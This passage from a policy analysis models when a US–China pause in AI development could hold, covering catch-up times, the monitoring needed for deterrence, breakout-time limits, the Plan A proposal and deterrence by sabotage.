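An incident channel could still make a later bargain easier to keep by reducing false alarms. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid, neither government could easily show that it was an accident. In the running example, cutting false alarms from 2 to 1 per cent of months would lower the required detection probability from 0.165 to 0.135.

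The two governments already practise some reciprocal restraint in trade, where each can read the other's rules. In November the United States tightened its chip controls and restricted Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. A forecast in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* was that renting from such centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. China's Commerce Ministry said the new rules violated the leaders' understandings, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its own curbs on mineral exports. China thus overlooked, at least for the time being, what it regarded as a defection, as a party following generous tit for tat sometimes does.

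### How a follower catches up

In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind the leader. Its own research depends on its chips and on how much its existing models help its researchers. It also learns from the leader, a process called diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month.

In the simplest version, the follower's own research closes a points of the gap each month, and diffusion closes a share k of whatever gap G remains. Once the leader stops, the follower catches up after

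ln(1 + kG/a)/k months.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, a is 3.4 and k is 13.3 per cent. The follower first gains 16.7 points a month, and at that speed would close the gap in six months. But when the gap has halved, diffusion adds only 6.7 points a month instead of 13.3, and near the end it adds almost nothing. Catching up therefore takes about twelve months.

Gan fitted the follower to the six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the full model, research also speeds up as compute grows and models improve, and diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress. That percentage comes from the fit, and nobody has measured it.

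During a pause the gap stays the same, but both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, which means research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after 24 months has the same gap to close but can do its own research four times as fast. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74, rather than to 3, because diffusion is no faster than before.

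### When both countries would keep the pause

The response window is the follower's catch-up time minus however long the leader needs to restart its research, which is zero in the main example. If the leader discovers the cheating within the window, it restarts and both countries race. If it doesn't, the cheat gets ahead. Each country has the same payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
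| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 if not caught in time | 1.0 |

To get these numbers, Gan values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at another 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither advances, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Gan subtracts 0.8 for advancing and 0.2 for pausing, so a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country. Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values of survival and control.

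A cheat gets 1.0 if it is caught in time and 3.2 if it isn't, while honesty brings 2.5. Honesty is at least as good if the chance of being caught in time is 32 per cent or more. Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires

m ≥ 0.383/w.

With a window of 12 months, m must be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. This is a low standard, since a cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government would need six times as much monitoring to reduce that to 10 per cent.

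Each country must also be willing to pay for the monitoring, which costs it 27m. A mutual pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an m above 0.056. At that limit, the window must be at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to a finding that deterrence needs (months) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
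| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. They would start to prefer racing at month 18.9, when the window shrinks to 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.45 months would be enough, and the pause could hold through month 31.8. A country that started cheating after that could not catch up before a planned 36-month pause ended. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could never start. If the leader needed two months to restart its research, it could rely on the pause only until month 10.9.

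These dates follow from the chosen inputs and are not forecasts. Gan also fixes the window for cheating by the leader at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, the last date can fall to month 12.4.

### Whether a bigger lead would help

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause between them would hold at the baseline cost of monitoring. This seems to support Amodei's view that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so they have room to slow down. Gan estimates that cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5.

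But a large lead can give the follower less reason to cooperate. If the leader would control 60 per cent of the technology rather than half, both when the two sides paused and when they raced, the follower would gain less from a pause and more from a successful breakout. The pause would then hold for only 2.9 months. Chip controls could therefore make China more likely to cheat, even if they also gave the United States more time to respond.

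It is also unclear how large a lead would satisfy the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A US promise to slow down once its lead is large enough has little value to China if nobody will say how large that is.

### A pause without paid monitoring

In Gan's model, both countries agree to the monitoring and pay for it, and its findings are true and public. Without monitoring, m is zero and both countries race, however long the response window is.

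Intelligence agencies could fill part of the gap. In an original calculation with the same payoffs, a 3.2 per cent monthly chance of detecting a breach is just enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause, and a 5 per cent chance is enough until about month 16. The running example needed 10.5 per cent, largely because a cheat in that example gains from the first month, while a cheat in Gan's model gains nothing until it gets ahead.

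But spies' reports are private and sometimes wrong. Gan leaves out both problems and says that they could make cooperation harder.

The threat to restart may also be hard to believe. Racing is far more dangerous in the AI Futures Project's scenario than the payoffs above imply, and in Gan's simulation of it, a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. A leader that discovered cheating would therefore rather keep waiting than join the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes racing less dangerous, but the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the pause can then hold only until month 10.4.

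### When a lead is decisive

Threats to end cooperation deter cheating because the cheater still wants something from the other party. A country that has permanently won the AI race may want nothing more from its rival, in which case the threat would not deter it.

In the running example, suppose a developer who cheats undetected for long enough wins outright, and winning is worth 100, compared with 20 for a lifetime of honest restraint. If its rival notices in time, both race as before. For the threat of a race to deter cheating, winning must take at least as many months of undetected cheating as the table shows. The arithmetic is this report's own.

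| Chance of noticing each month (q) | If winning is worth 100 | If winning is worth 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 0.15 | 14 months | 26 months |
| 0.105 | Never enough | Never enough |

Without a decisive prize, a q of 0.105 was just enough to deter cheating, because it left a side indifferent between cheating and complying. With the prize, cheating also offers a chance of victory, so the same q no longer deters it, however long winning takes.

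The other mechanisms also work less well. Splitting an obligation into steps doesn't deter a party that is about to win, because it no longer needs the remaining steps. It may also be able to ignore the loss of a deposit. Forgiving a first alarm, which worked well in experiments, uses up some of the time available to respond. Moving first is also riskier, because a country that falls behind while waiting for a reply may not be able to recover.

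A lead in AI might not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But even if the leader stays paused for all 36 months, it restarts with much faster research and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can use it before then, for example in a cyberattack. A country that lost the AI race but kept its nuclear weapons could also still threaten the winner.

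### Plan A, breakout time and sabotage

Proposals for restraining the two countries differ in what happens first and in how much they depend on inspectors.

| Proposal | Sequence | Need for inspectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | Agree first, pause six years later, restart after another five | High throughout |
| Pause defined by breakout time | Reduce models or chips until cheating would take years, then adjust | High at the start, but they have longer to find a breach |
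| Deterrence by sabotage | No agreement needed, and attacks follow a suspected bid to win | None, but intelligence must be fast and accurate |

In Gan's summary of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters.

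The five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months that Gan's example can support. Supporters could reply that the response window shrinks because chips keep accumulating, and that inspectors who count chips could also enforce a freeze on new ones. Under a freeze, only better algorithms could make a follower's own research faster in month 50 than in month 1. The six years before the pause would also allow time to develop verification, which Harack and colleagues expected to take about five years. But this reply holds only if both countries let inspectors in and neither develops dangerous systems before 2035.

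A pause could instead define its limit by breakout time, the time a cheat would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran worked this way, aiming to keep Iran about a year from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, up from two or three months. The other parties lifted sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and sent most of its enriched uranium abroad. After the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then exceeded them in announced steps.

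With AI, the parties would choose a breakout time of perhaps two or three years, so that they would have time to respond even if their estimate were badly wrong. They could permit weaker models with more chips or stronger models with fewer, and tighten either limit if algorithms improved. Under Gan's deterrence condition, a two-year breakout time would require a finding only once every 63 months on average, half the rate needed for a one-year breakout time.

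The strongest objection is that nobody can measure breakout time for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and calculate how long enrichment would take. They can't do the same for AI, because each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, and an algorithmic discovery could cut breakout time from years to months. The models available in 2026 may also be too close to the danger level. Deleting them wouldn't reassure a rival, because nobody could prove that no copies remained.

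The parties could respond by reducing chips, since a rival can see when large data centres close, but the cuts would have to be deep. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, halving that speed means giving up three-quarters of the chips. A wide margin would allow for some error in the estimate but make the agreement harder to accept.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence that needs no agreement, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that saw a rival trying to achieve dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It might start by covertly interfering with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and finally bomb data centres. Neither side would try to achieve dominance because each would expect the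 other to respond this way. The threat can work even if a lead would be decisive, because a state would act before its rival won and wouldn't need proof that would convince a court.

However, the state must recognise the dangerous project in time. New algorithms and research in existing data centres are as hard to detect here as they are under a compute cap. Bombing a data centre won't help if copies of the model are already elsewhere. It could also start a war between nuclear powers, so the rival may doubt that the state would do it.

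Hendrycks and his co-authors can reply that the largest projects still need large, visible sites, and that a state could start with sabotage that kills nobody. Even a modest chance of losing a training run worth billions of dollars might discourage investment in it. This reply is more convincing for a giant new data centre than for a discovery that runs on existing chips.

False alarms are also far more dangerous under this arrangement than under a pause, where the usual response is to resume research. A state that got a false alarm in 2 per cent of months would have about a 22 per cent chance of at least one in a year. The incident channel announced in September could help, because a government could ask what was running in a suspicious data centre before attacking it, though it would still have to decide whether to believe the answer.
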